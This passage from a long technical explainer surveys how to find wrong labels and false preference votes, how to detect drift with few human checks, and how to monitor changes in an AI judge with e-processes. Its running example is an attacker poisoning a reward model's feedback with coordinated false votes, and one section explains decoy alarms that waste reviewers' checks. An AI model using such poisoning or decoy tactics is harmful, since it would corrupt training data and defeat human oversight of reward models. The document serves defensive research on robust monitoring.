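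To reach 90% correct labels, random selection needed 2.5 times as many new labels as even an ordinary model on the photos, and 3 times as many on the X-rays. The largest reduction was about fourfold. Relabelling also improved models trained on the data. A standard classifier trained with 30% of the labels wrong was right on 64.1% of test photos. After annotators had relabelled about a third of the training photos, this rose to between 68.4% and 70.9%, depending on the model that chose the photos. With perfect labels it was 73.6%.

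A model that has memorised a wrong label predicts that label, so the label gets a low score. The ordinary model reproduced 45.5% of the wrong photo labels it had trained on, while a model that first learned from the images without labels reproduced only 12.6%. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied models that had fitted nearly all of their wrong labels. A randomly chosen wrong label had a larger loss than a randomly chosen right one only 73% to 76% of the time. Their score, which uses the direction in which each label pushes the model during training, ranked the wrong label higher 94% to 96% of the time.

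Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the labels used to evaluate models before those used to train them. In one test with 40% of the evaluation labels wrong, the worse of two models scored slightly higher, at 46.5% to 45.9%, although their true accuracies were 65.8% and 69.9%. Relabelling the most suspicious 10% of the images was just enough to rank the models correctly. A developer who compares reward models on recent votes could make the same mistake.

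### Checking old labels or buying new ones

Money spent on relabeling an item could instead buy a label for a new one. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, compared ways to allocate 12,000 labels on four language tasks. Their cleaning method labels 10,000 items once, trains a model, and then collects two more labels for each of the 1,000 items with the largest loss (the cross-entropy in Bernhardt's score). The table shows the resulting scores, averaged over the models they trained.

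| Use of 12,000 labels | Offensive language | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items once | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 items three times | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 10,000 items once, 1,000 of them twice more | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Labelling everything three times did worst on every task. Cleaning did best of the three, but its lead over labelling 12,000 items once was at most 0.7 points, and scores varied by about 0.5 to 4.5 points between training runs. An automatic correction method that needed no second labels did slightly better than cleaning on the first two tasks, scoring 81.8 and 59.2.

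Choosing the right items to relabel mattered more. A mid-sized model scored 55.8 on sentiment when Chen and colleagues picked the 1,000 items at random, 57.4 when they picked them by loss, and 57.2 when they relabelled nothing. But only 56.8% of the sentiment labels picked by loss were wrong. A later test suggested that cleaning 2,000 of 8,000 items would have been a better split.

The same trade-off arises when different kinds of label have different costs. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for dividing a fixed budget between correct answers and pairwise preferences. In the code example, this would mean choosing between running two programs and asking someone which they prefer. The decision is simpler for ordinary votes. Users supply new ones for free and only trusted judgements are scarce, so the developer has little reason to spend the budget on more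 votes.

### When to ask another annotator

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, score labeled and unlabeled items on the same scale. For each item, they estimate the probability that the current best label is right by taking a weighted average of the model's prediction, the probability implied by each annotator's label, and a neutral value of 1/K, where K is the number of possible labels. The item with the lowest average gets the next label. For an unlabeled item, the average includes only the model's prediction and the neutral value.

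Suppose there are two possible answers, all weights are equal and annotators match the consensus 80% of the time. A user voted for the shorter answer, but the model is 90% sure that people prefer the longer one. The best label is then "longer", with a score of

(0.90 + 0.50 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.533.

A new comparison on which the model is also 90% sure scores (0.90 + 0.50)/2 = 0.700, so getting a second opinion on the old vote is the better choice. A new comparison on which the model is only 55% sure scores 0.525 and takes priority over both. If the old vote had agreed with the model, it would have scored 0.733 and the developer would not have checked it again.

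In tests with simulated annotators, allowing second opinions never made the final model noticeably worse. Goh and Mueller call relabelling vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong. Their method also beat Bernhardt's score on a set of robot sensor readings that already had labels, probably because it accounts for how many people labelled each item and how reliable they are. But it measures an annotator's reliability by agreement with other annotators, so a colluding majority would get high weights.

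In *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, Forhad and Shi (2026) ask the same annotator again instead of paying for a second one. They reserve 20% of the budget for rechecking labels that lie close to the model's decision boundary or differ from those of similar items. On a standard set of handwritten digits with 30% of labels wrong, the final model was right 95% of the time, compared with 91% for ActiveLab and 88% for random relabelling. On a set of colour photos, it was right 47% of the time, compared with 43% for random relabelling.

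If each new label replaces the old one, rechecking helps only when the chosen labels are wrong more often than the annotator is. Suppose the annotator errs 30% of the time and a share h of the rechecked labels is wrong. Rechecking then fixes 0.7h of the labels and spoils 0.3(1 − h), a net gain of h − 0.3. Random rechecking gains nothing on average, since h is then 0.3. In one test, however, random relabelling did better than none (74.2% to 70.1%), which this arithmetic doesn't explain. The arithmetic also assumes independent errors, so it doesn't apply to deliberate false votes.

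### Checking preference labels made by a model

Many developers now let an AI judge compare answers and have people review only some of its decisions. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, estimate for each comparison the probability q that a human would agree with the judge. They send people the comparisons with the highest query score, which combines

1 − |2q − 1|

with measures of how much the item could change the model, how much it differs from items that people have already checked, and how much support it has from trusted items nearby. The expression is 1 when q is 50% and only 0.1 when q is 5%. Bernhardt's method would send people a decision that is 95% likely to be wrong, whereas AURA tends to reverse it without asking anyone.

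After each round, AURA also uses the human checks to update q for similar comparisons. A confirmed decision raises q for its neighbours, and a rejected one lowers it. The table shows results on coding questions, judged against human preferences. The baseline is the best of four simpler methods trained on more human checks.

| AI judge | Judge alone | AURA | Human checks | Best rival | Human checks |
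|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9% | 67.2% | About 101 | 63.2% | 590 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7% | 77.7% | About 279 | 59.2% | 1,777 |

The Qwen result varied by almost 10 points between runs. The choice of checks also accounts for little of the improvement. With a third judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, AURA gained 3.33 points when it chose the checks and 2.80 when it picked them at random. Without the step that spreads evidence to similar comparisons, accuracy was 10 points lower than with the judge alone.

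That step would be risky on the example stream. A false vote for a short code answer has the same content as an honest one, so confirming an honest vote would also raise confidence in the attacker's votes.

### What the score selects after a change

All of these methods assume that the right label stays the same. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011), on filtering wrong labels automatically, says that a key question is how to tell exceptions from noise. When people's preferences really change, the first votes to reflect the change are exceptions, and a model trained on old feedback ranks them as suspicious.

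Suppose the developer uses a reward model from before the change on code. It predicts that short and long answers will win equally often overall, but on a tenth of comparisons it gives one answer a 95% chance of being chosen. That answer is the shorter one in half of these comparisons and the longer one in the other half, and before the change people chose it 95% of the time. A week contains 1,000 such comparisons, 300 of them about code. A vote against one of these predictions scores 2.797 and goes to the top of the list.

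The table shows what the developer then finds, assuming that drift has raised the share of votes for shorter answers to 95% on every kind of code comparison and that reviewers have the same taste as honest users do now.

| | If the change is drift | If the change is corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Code votes at the top of the list | 150 | 137 |
| Other votes at the top of the list | 35 | 35 |
| Share of these votes that are about code | 81% | 80% |
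| Share of these votes that reviewers disagree with | 26% | 95% |
| False votes in the whole stream | 0% | 27% |

About 80% of the checks go to code, compared with 30% under random selection. Most of the selected code votes favor a shorter answer where people used to prefer the longer one. Reviewers will agree with such a vote 95% of the time under drift and 5% of the time under corruption, so each check gives 2.65 nats of evidence, compared with 0.495 for a random code comparison. Two checks are usually enough for odds of 100 to 1, or about seven if reviewers make mistakes as often as the ten people who repeated their comparisons.

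Reviewers whose taste hasn't changed since last year would disagree with 95% of the selected votes under either explanation, so their checks couldn't show which one is correct.

### Why disagreement among selected votes exaggerates corruption

In both columns, the disagreement rate overstates the share of false votes in the stream. If the change is corruption, 95% of the selected votes fail the check, but only 27% of the stream is false. If the change is drift, 26% fail, though nobody has cast a false vote. About 33 of those 48 failures are outside code and come from honest people who disagreed with a 95% majority.

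The same thing happened in Bernhardt and colleagues' evaluation test, where 40% of all labels were wrong but 86.8% to 97.5% of the selected images had wrong labels, depending on how the errors arose. The ranking is meant to pick out wrong labels, so the selected items don't represent the rest. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct for this, because votes below the cut-off had no chance of selection.

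Checking only selected labels can still give a lower limit on errors. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets and had people check them. The checks confirmed errors in at least 3.3% of the labels on average, and the algorithm may have missed others. With preference votes, even this lower limit is uncertain, because an apparent error may be honest disagreement. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39.0% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, are noisy, compared with 3.6% in HelpSteer. Much of the 39.0% could be such disagreement, since the paper also notes that people disagree more about ambiguous prompts.

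The developer should therefore split the budget between the two tasks. Twenty checks from the top of the list are enough to tell drift from corruption on code. The other 180 can go to randomly drawn votes, which give an estimate for the whole stream once the developer allows for honest disagreement.

### Correcting votes without a check

A developer with few reviewers may want to let the model correct the votes. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) defines cleaning preference data as removing or correcting unreliable votes, and groups the methods by whether they use an AI judge, a reward model's scores or simple rules. Automatic methods can work very well when the right answers are fixed. Li and colleagues removed every image label that their score flagged, without human checks, and raised accuracy by up to 47 points. Removing the same number of labels at random had no such effect.

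*RE-PO* (2025) keeps suspicious votes but gives them less weight. It gave a weight of 0.037 to a vote on a prompt that asked for a single number from 1 to 14, where the recorded winner added pages of irrelevant problems. The low weight is sensible because the winning answer broke an explicit instruction. But if a programmer starts to prefer short answers, their votes can also contradict a confident prediction, and a weight calculated from an old model would be just as low.

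On the example stream, automatic correction would erase the drift. The old model is 95% sure on 300 of the code comparisons. After honest drift, 285 of the votes on these comparisons are for the shorter answer and 15 are for the longer one. If the developer reverses every vote that contradicts the model, the result is 150 votes for each, the even split that programmers have abandoned. If the developer deletes those votes instead, the remaining votes all agree with the old predictions, so the retraining data contains no evidence against them. The next model then looks even more reliable on the cleaned data, and the developer may trust it to remove more votes the following week.

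A newer model doesn't solve the problem if the votes are false. After training on the changed stream, it predicts that 95% of code votes will favour the shorter answer, so it flags the 150 votes for the longer one. If the change is corruption, those 150 votes are all honest, and deleting them leaves 100% of the code votes on the attacker's side. Bernhardt and colleagues warn that random selection can be better than their ranking when most labels are wrong, as 90% of the code votes would be in this case.

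Human checks protect against both errors. If reviewers share the users' taste, they confirm 95% of the flagged votes for shorter code answers after honest drift, and those votes stay in the data. But *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that relabelling can miss errors or introduce new ones, although its comparison of detection methods assumes that every new label is correct.

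Knowing how often votes are false would also help, but that is what the developer is trying to find out. *Online Multi-Label Classification under Noisy and Changing Label Distribution* (2024) handles wrong labels and real change together by assuming that the error rate for each label is known. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that error rates in preference data vary from one comparison to another, while older correction methods generally assume a uniform rate. In the example's corruption case, 90% of votes on code are false and none are false elsewhere, so a correction based on the 27% average would be too weak on code and would distort honest votes on every other subject.

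The model that selects which labels to check can be trained on new, trusted judgements, so that it relies on neither the old votes nor the suspect ones. *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (2026) does this for microscope images in which untrained annotators sometimes drew one box around several deposits. Pathologists first label a random set of images, and a model trained on their labels then helps to choose and correct other labels.

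A budget of 200 checks a week is too small to train a whole reward model this way, but the developer can adjust the old one where reviewers have confirmed a change. If reviewers choose the shorter code answer 95% of the time, the developer can set the model's prediction for code to that rate. Votes for the shorter answer then score −0.147 instead of up to 2.797 and drop from the top of the list. The 150 votes for longer code answers replace them, and most of these probably come from programmers who still like a full explanation.

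## Deciding when and where in the stream to look

In the code example, the developer already knows which votes have changed. In an ordinary week nobody knows which subject will change next, and 200 checks have to cover the whole stream. Spreading the checks evenly may leave too few on each subject to reveal a change, but putting most of them on one subject can leave a change elsewhere unnoticed.

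### Searching for a local change

Pyeon, Cacciarelli and Paynabar (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity*, propose a method for this problem called PASS. A model predicts a number, such as the price of electricity, from several inputs, and its operator can afford to look up only a few true values at each step. The relation between inputs and true values may change in one small region and stay the same everywhere else. The operator first divides the input space into a grid of cells and records when each cell last had a check. Each step then runs as follows:

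1. Spend a share 1 − ε of the checks on following up earlier errors. Pick a past item with probability proportional to its squared prediction error, and check a new item close to it.
2. Spend the remaining share ε on exploring. Pick a cell at random and accept it with a probability that grows with the time since its last check. If it fails, pick another.
3. Summarise the new errors in one number, s, such as the average of the largest few or the logarithm of their variance.
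4. Update a running average of s, and raise an alarm if it passes a limit.

The running average is

zₜ = λ × max(0, sₜ − s₀) + (1 − λ) × zₜ₋₁,

where s₀ is the normal value of s and λ was 0.2 in the simulations. If s stays 1 above normal, z rises to 0.20, 0.36 and 0.49 over three steps, so a modest excess that persists can set off the alarm as surely as one extreme reading.

Pyeon and colleagues tested PASS on four mathematical functions with two to eight inputs, checking 20 true values per step. They set the alarm threshold so that a false alarm came after 200 steps on average, then shifted the true values in 1% of the input space. When PASS used half of its checks for exploration, the delay before the alarm was 38.62% shorter on average than with random sampling. An older method that monitors the model's parameters was often slower than random sampling, because a change in a small region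 hardly affects them. Letting PASS choose that method's checks cut its delay by 50.38%, so most of the gain seems to come from where the checks are made rather than from the type of alarm.

The table shows how the delay depends on the exploration share. Delays are in steps after a sudden change, averaged over the four functions, and change sizes are in standard deviations of the random noise.

| Size of change | 20% exploration | 50% exploration | 80% exploration |
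|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 113 | 131 | 156 |
| 2 | 41 | 47 | 67 |
| 3 | 18 | 21 | 28 |

A delay of 41 steps uses 820 checks, or about four weeks of the developer's budget. With 80% exploration, the alarm for the smallest change came not much sooner than 200 steps, when it would have sounded even without a change.

Low exploration did well partly because the follow-up checks are also spread widely before the change, when no region has unusually large errors. When a change built up gradually and covered 3% of the space, an even split often matched or beat 20% exploration. Pyeon and colleagues recommend an exploration share between 20% and 50%.

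They also tried PASS on British electricity prices, with 2020 as the normal year and the energy crisis of 2022 as the change. PASS used 8 of each day's 48 half-hourly prices and raised alarms around 9 March and 16 August, much like a monitor that used all 48. Random sampling with 8 prices a day missed the March change and caught only the August one. The follow-up checks showed where the model had failed, mostly between 4 and 5 pm. This is a single year of prices, so luck in the random draws may account for some of the difference.

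### Adapting the method to votes

Pyeon and colleagues say that PASS extends naturally to models that predict categories, but it can miss changes in votes. Suppose the old reward model gives the shorter code answer a 50% chance of being chosen. Whichever answer a reviewer chooses, the error is 0.5 in size. The errors therefore stay the same size if reviewers go from choosing the shorter answer 50% of the time to choosing it 95% of the time. Their variance falls, but the alarm responds only to a rise, so PASS would miss the change on code.

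Allocating follow-up checks in proportion to average squared error would waste some of them on stable subjects. Even if the model's predictions are perfect, the average squared error is 0.25 where people split evenly and 0.0475 where 95% of them agree, so evenly split subjects would get over five times as many follow-ups for no good reason.

The developer can avoid both problems by averaging the errors within each subject and keeping their signs. On code, this average rises from 0 to 0.45 if honest taste has changed. The same checks can also supply a second comparison, between the reviewers' choices and the recorded votes:

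| Difference in the share choosing short code answers | Drift | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers now, minus the old model's prediction | 45 points | 0 |
| Recorded votes, minus reviewers now | 0 | 45 points |

### Pacing checks over a long stream

PASS makes the same number of checks at every step. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) varies the number while keeping to a long-run budget. The paper is about image classifiers that continue to adjust after release as the incoming pictures change, for example by becoming blurred. Pictures arrive in batches, usually of 64, and a person labels one picture in some of the batches.

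Their rule scores each batch by how many of its pictures the model classifies confidently, and compares the score with those of recent batches. It requests a label if the score is in the top share

r + (r × t − u) / H,

where r is the intended share of batches with a label, t is the number of batches so far, u is the number of labels already used, and H controls how quickly the rule corrects a surplus or shortfall. Suppose r is 50%, H is 20, and the rule has used 46 labels by batch 100. It is four labels behind, so the share rises to 50% + 4/20 = 70%, and lower-scoring batches now qualify. If the shortfall exceeds a set margin, the next batch gets a label whatever its score. The rule doesn't need to know how long the stream will last, which suits a chatbot with no planned end date.

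With labels for half of the batches, the classifier's error on a continuous stream of corrupted images was 54.2%, compared with 54.9% when the labels were evenly spaced or randomly timed. When the classifier restarted at each new type of corruption, its error was 52.3%, against 53.8% for even spacing and 53.6% for random timing. On three other image collections, the advantage averaged between 0.3 and 0.9 points. These gains are small compared with the benefit of having any labels. On one collection, labelling a fifth of the batches reduced the error from 66.78% to 59.12%.

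The score favours batches on which the model is fairly confident, because a single correction improves the model more reliably there. Choosing batches by average uncertainty instead gave an error 0.82 points higher. A developer looking for false votes needs a different score, such as how far a subject's votes have moved, but can keep the pacing formula. Huzaifa and colleagues also found that performance fell sharply when labels arrived late. They didn't consider an attacker.

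A developer can use one rule to set the number of checks and another to choose the items. In *Maintaining IoT Device Identification under Concept Drift via Budget-Aware Traffic Labeling*, Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2026) used over two years of network traffic from 21 types of household device to keep a device classifier up to date. They used a drift detector to set how many items to label, but picked the items uniformly at random. When they instead retrained on items that the detector had picked, the classifier learned only part of the new behaviour. A developer who retrains on reviewers' judgements could likewise collect more of them when a detector signals drift, but draw the comparisons at random.

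### Changes that an attacker has faked

An alarm may also respond to a change that isn't real. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call this adversarial concept drift and divide the attacks into two types:

| Attack | What the attacker adds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single poisoned items | Isolated items with wrong labels or altered features | Slows or exaggerates the response to a real change |
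| A whole false concept | Many items that agree with one another | Sets off false alarms, and misdirects or cancels the response to a real change |

Constructing a false concept takes more knowledge of the data, but ordinary outlier filters won't catch it because its items are consistent with each other. The 2,700 false votes for short code answers are an attack of this kind.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns a compressed description of typical items and reconstructs new ones from it. It tracks the trend in the reconstruction error and signals drift when the trend in one small batch no longer helps to predict the trend in the next. Two additions limit how much false items affect what the network learns. One gives less weight to items with unusually large errors, and the other switches off inputs that look like noise.

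They tested it on 12 streams of at least a million items each, either flipping 5% to 25% of the labels at random or inserting 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 items. The table gives robustness scores, averaged over the streams, for this detector and WSTD, the best-ranked of five existing detectors.

| Attack | Labels available | New detector | WSTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single items | All | 0.82 | 0.66 |
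| Single items | 5% to 30% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| False concepts | All | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| False concepts | 5% to 30% | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The paper's formula defines the score as the share of performance lost, but the paper treats higher scores as better, so the numbers probably show the share retained. The ranking is clearer than the exact values, since the new detector came first on every stream.

Because the detector has no trusted labels, Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks from real changes by assuming that a real change becomes increasingly common, while attacks come and go and make up a small part of the data. Their tests satisfy this assumption, because even 100 false concepts contain only 25,000 items, at most 2.5% of a stream. In the code example, false votes make up 27% of the stream and the attacker can continue for months, so a detector built on this assumption would probably accept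 the false votes as genuine. It may also discount the first honest votes for a new taste, as label-cleaning methods can. Hossain and colleagues' limit on rules that use only observable features also applies if an attacker imitates a gradual change in taste.

### Drawing checks away from the real target

Korycki and Krawczyk point out that a false change does damage even when an expert recognises it. The false items look informative, so the system sends them for labelling, which uses up the expert's time. An attacker can exploit this by causing an alarm on one subject while changing the votes on another.

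The developer needs few judgements to dismiss an obvious decoy. If the votes on a subject jump from an even split to 95%, about six fresh judgements are enough to show that honest people don't share the preference. Faint decoys take many more. Suppose the example stream consists of 20 subjects with 500 comparisons each. On a subject where people split evenly, 50 false votes, as many as one average account casts in a week, raise the share for short answers to 55%. That rise is 2.2 standard deviations, enough to set off a sensitive alarm. The developer then needs about 920 judgements, more than four weeks' budget, to establish at odds of 100 to 1 whether honest people's share is 55% or still 50%.

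The developer can therefore cap the checks on each alarm, for example at 20, and run more only if the accumulated evidence justifies it. The cap leaves some faint changes unresolved, but these do less harm while they stay faint.

A minimum rate of random checks limits the total delay that decoys can cause, which would otherwise have no limit. Suppose the developer reserves 20% of the budget, or 40 checks a week, and spreads it evenly over the 20 subjects. Each subject then gets two checks a week regardless of what happens on the others. If honest preferences on one subject change as much as in the code example, the developer needs about nine checks to detect the change, which takes four and a half weeks on average. Without decoys, spreading the whole budget evenly would give each subject ten checks a week and reveal the change within a week. In general, if the attacker can't influence a share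 ε of the checks, decoys can make detection take at most 1/ε times as long as it would with the whole budget spread evenly.

PASS's exploration share is a reserve of this kind, and Pyeon and colleagues prove that its rule never permanently abandons a cell. But the proof gives no useful deadline for checking a cell when there are many of them. Their eight-input test had 65,536 cells, and ten exploratory checks per step can reach at most 2,000 of them in 200 steps. A developer who wants a deadline has to use broad subjects, which risks diluting a change that affects only a few questions.

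Decoys also weaken the case for low exploration. In the simulations, follow-up checks were scattered until the real change began, but a decoy would already have concentrated them elsewhere. With half of the budget reserved for exploration, each subject gets five checks a week, and a change as large as the one on code takes about two weeks to find. The other 100 checks can follow up five alarms at 20 each.

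The reserve should also be separate from any pacing rule. With r at 2% and H at 100 in the formula of Huzaifa and colleagues, being two checks ahead of schedule lowers the share to zero. An attacker could set off a burst of alarms and then act while the share is zero. The minimum rate that Huzaifa and colleagues set doesn't prevent this, because it only corrects for too few checks.

Even a reserve is weak against very small attacks. If 100 of the week's 10,000 votes are false, 40 random checks have a 33% chance of including at least one, or 80% over four weeks.

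### Whether targeted checks improve an average

Adaptive checking may bring little benefit if the developer only wants an overall figure, such as the share of honest people who prefer short answers. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, estimate such averages by combining a model's predictions with a limited number of human labels. Each item contributes

f + c × (y − f) / π,

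where f is the prediction, y is the human label, π is the probability of checking the item, and c is 1 if a check takes place and 0 otherwise. Dividing by π keeps the average right for the same reason as in the financial audits. They show that the best π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on that kind of item. Since this size is unknown, they estimate it and mix the resulting rule half and half with a fixed rate.

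Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran this method on a post-election survey in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* and found that the fixed rate alone gave slightly narrower margins of error than the mixture. In further tests on the same survey, politeness scores, wine ratings and artificial data, a rule that quickly settled at the fixed rate performed about as well as the uncertainty-driven one.

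They also prove a theorem that someone could easily read as saying that targeted checks are pointless. It covers only rules that set π before looking at the current item. For these rules, the part of the variance that depends on checking is

(average squared error of the predictions) / π,

which always falls as π rises. A rule that learns from experience to keep this small therefore ends up at the highest rate allowed. The theorem doesn't contradict Zrnic and Candès, whose best rule does look at the item.

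The theorem also offers little guidance on timing. It limits π to the same maximum in every round, so checks left unused in a quiet week can't be carried over to a busy one. If they could, the formula would assign more checks to weeks when the model's errors were larger. The benefit could still be modest. If the typical error doubled in one week out of ten, the best schedule would need only about 7% fewer checks than a steady one.

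Targeting checks by subject has a similarly small effect on estimates of an average. Suppose people split evenly on half of the subjects and 95% of them agree on the other half. A perfect model's typical error is then 0.5 on the first half and 0.22 on the second, and the best targeting needs about 13% fewer checks than a fixed rate. Imperfect estimates of these errors can easily cancel this gain, which may help explain the experiments.

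Random checks can miss a change confined to a small part of the stream. Sfyraki and Wang assume that the data come from one fixed distribution and estimate only its mean. If honest preference rises from 50% to 95% on questions that make up 1% of the stream, the overall average rises by only 0.45 percentage points. An estimate from 200 random checks has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too large to detect that change. About nine checks on those questions would reveal it, but random sampling supplies only two a week.

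The developer can still estimate the overall share from the 100 random checks alone, because all subjects have the same number of comparisons and each gets five checks.

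## Telling a changed judge from a changed product with a fixed set of items

A reviewer's judgement is a useful reference only while the reviewer keeps judging in the same way. Companies that monitor chatbots often use another AI model as the judge, and its provider can update that model without notice. When the average score falls, either the product got worse or the judge got stricter. A team that guesses wrong may roll back a healthy product or ignore a real fault. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes by having the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of old items. Preference votes raise a similar question of whether the raters or the product changed.

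### Why constant testing causes false alarms

A monitoring team can compare recent scores with older ones and calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. Suppose the team raises an alarm when the p-value is below 5%. If it tests once, on an amount of data fixed in advance, its false alarm rate is 5%. If it tests again after every new score, each test is another chance for a false alarm, so the overall rate rises above 5%.

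Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Tests on accumulating data share most of that data, so the rate rises less. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes McPherson's calculation that ten tests during a medical trial raise the rate from 5% to nearly 20%. Requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each test would bring the rate back to 5%, but only for ten planned tests.

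A monitor has no planned end, and repeating an ordinary significance test on unlimited data can push the false alarm rate to 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) explains. In a simulation from *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), respondents chose between options at random, and testing after every ten respondents produced false positives far more often than the intended 5%. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to the same habit of checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

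### Betting that something has changed

Ramdas and colleagues describe tests that remain valid even when the results are checked constantly. In these tests, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The odds are fair if the hypothesis is true, so no strategy makes money on average. If the gambler becomes rich, the hypothesis is probably false.

Suppose reviewers used to split evenly between short and long code answers. Before each new check, the gambler bets half their wealth, at even odds, that the reviewer will choose the shorter answer. Their wealth grows by half after a win and shrinks by half after a loss.

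| Checks | Reviewer's choice | Wealth after each check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Shorter | $1.50, $2.25, $3.38, $5.06 |
| 5 | Longer | $2.53 |
| 6 to 11 | Shorter | $3.80, $5.70, $8.54, $12.81, $19.22, $28.83 |

To keep the false alarm rate to at most 5%, the team raises the alarm when the wealth reaches $20, which happens here on the eleventh check. To see why, suppose many gamblers play this game when nothing has changed, and each stops on reaching $20. Their average wealth stays at $1, and nobody's wealth is ever negative. If more than one gambler in 20 reached $20, the average would be above $1, so at most 5% of them ever reach it, however long they play. This is Ville's inequality, published in 1939. For any permitted rate α, the alarm threshold is 1/α dollars.

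Statisticians call the gambler's running wealth an e-process. More generally, an e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains that the team can multiply e-values from successive weeks, even if it collected the second week's data because the first week looked promising. The team can also interpret wealth below the limit. In *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting* (2024), for example, a gambler stops at $16, which is still reasonable evidence of a change.

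The gambler must fix each stake before seeing the result and should never stake everything, because one loss would then reduce the wealth to zero for good. If the new rate is known to be 95%, the best stake is 90% of the wealth. A win then multiplies the wealth by 1.9 and a loss multiplies it by 0.1, as in Wald's test. Stark's running total in the Monterey audit was also a gambler's wealth, with 28% of it staked on each ballot being a vote for Lewis. If the new rate is unknown, the gambler can adjust the stakes based on past results.

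### The anchor set and the guard window

Li uses two monitors. In the main one, a cheap AI judge scores every item the product produces, and a strong judge scores a random sample of them to correct the cheap judge's errors. A separate e-process for each combination of topic and quality, such as the helpfulness of creative writing, measures the evidence that the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below normal on a scale from 0 to 1. One dataset has 30 combinations, so each e-process must reach 30/0.1 = 300 before it raises an alarm, which keeps the total false alarm rate at 10%. Separating the topics is necessary because a version that pooled them never detected a mild fall on one topic, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items.

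The other monitor watches the strong judge. It uses an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with stored human labels. At regular intervals, such as after every fifth item, the system picks a random anchor and has the current judge score it. If y is that score and h is the stored human score, the rescaled gap between them is

g = (y − h + 1) / 2.

Let g₀ be the average gap over the whole set when monitoring starts. For each quality, one gambler bets that the judge has become stricter and multiplies their wealth by 1 + λ(g₀ − g), where λ sets the size of the stake. Another bets that the judge has become more lenient and multiplies theirs by 1 + λ(g − g₀). Five qualities and two directions make ten gamblers, and each one's wealth must reach 10/0.1 = 100.

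If the judge's scores fall by 0.10, g falls by 0.05. With λ = 1, each anchor then multiplies the first gambler's wealth by about 1.05. Without noise, the alarm would come after about 94 anchors, or 470 items if every fifth item is an anchor. If g₀ is 0.5, the gambler can raise λ to 2 without risking negative wealth, and the alarm would then come after about 48 anchors.

The guard-window rule combines the two monitors into one verdict. W is a number of items chosen in advance, and "system" means the product.

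| Main monitor | Anchor monitor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | No alarm | None |
| No alarm | Alarm | Judge |
| Alarm | Alarm before it or up to W items after it | Judge |
| Alarm | No alarm up to W items after it | System |

An anchor alarm takes priority because the main monitor relies on the strong judge's scores. If the judge and the product have both changed, the verdict is "judge", and the team has to fix the judge before it can detect the change in the product.

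Li proves four propositions about this design:

1. The probability that the anchors ever raise a false alarm is at most the chosen rate, 10% here, however long the monitoring lasts.
2. Only a change in the judge can move the anchors, because their content and human labels are fixed. If only the product changes, the verdict is "judge" at most 10% of the time. If nothing changes, either monitor raises an alarm at most 20% of the time.
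3. If the judge changes, the rule blames the product only when the main alarm comes more than W items before the anchor alarm. A wider window or more frequent anchors make this less likely, and a more sensitive main monitor makes it more likely.
4. The monitors work independently, so changing the budget of one doesn't affect when the other raises an alarm.

Li also states that a larger anchor set brings the alarm sooner, but the proof doesn't establish this. A system that rescores one anchor at a time collects scores at the same rate with 50 anchors as with 200. The limit on false alarms assumes that g₀ is exact, which is true in the experiments because an unchanged judge's scores come from storage and never vary. A judge that scores the same anchor differently on different days would provide only an estimate of g₀.

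### Two real changes of judge

Li tested the method on 1,498 chatbot answers from HelpSteer2, which people had rated on five qualities, and 1,498 summaries from the TL;DR dataset, rated on four. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strong judge and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the cheap one. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, with the change at item 300, and Li ran each setting 60 times with different random draws. In the main set-up, the strong judge scored 30% of the items and rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item.

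To test a real version change, Li replaced the strong judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. Its average scores differed from the old judge's by between −0.01 and +0.07. The anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2, after a median of about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 runs on TL;DR, after a median of about 555. Another table in the paper gives a detection rate of 97% for HelpSteer2, probably because it leaves out two runs in which the alarm came before the change.

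The change of judge version was not mistaken for a product change in any run, but the anchors are only part of the reason. The main monitor responds only to falling scores, as Li acknowledges, and the new judge raised nearly all the scores.

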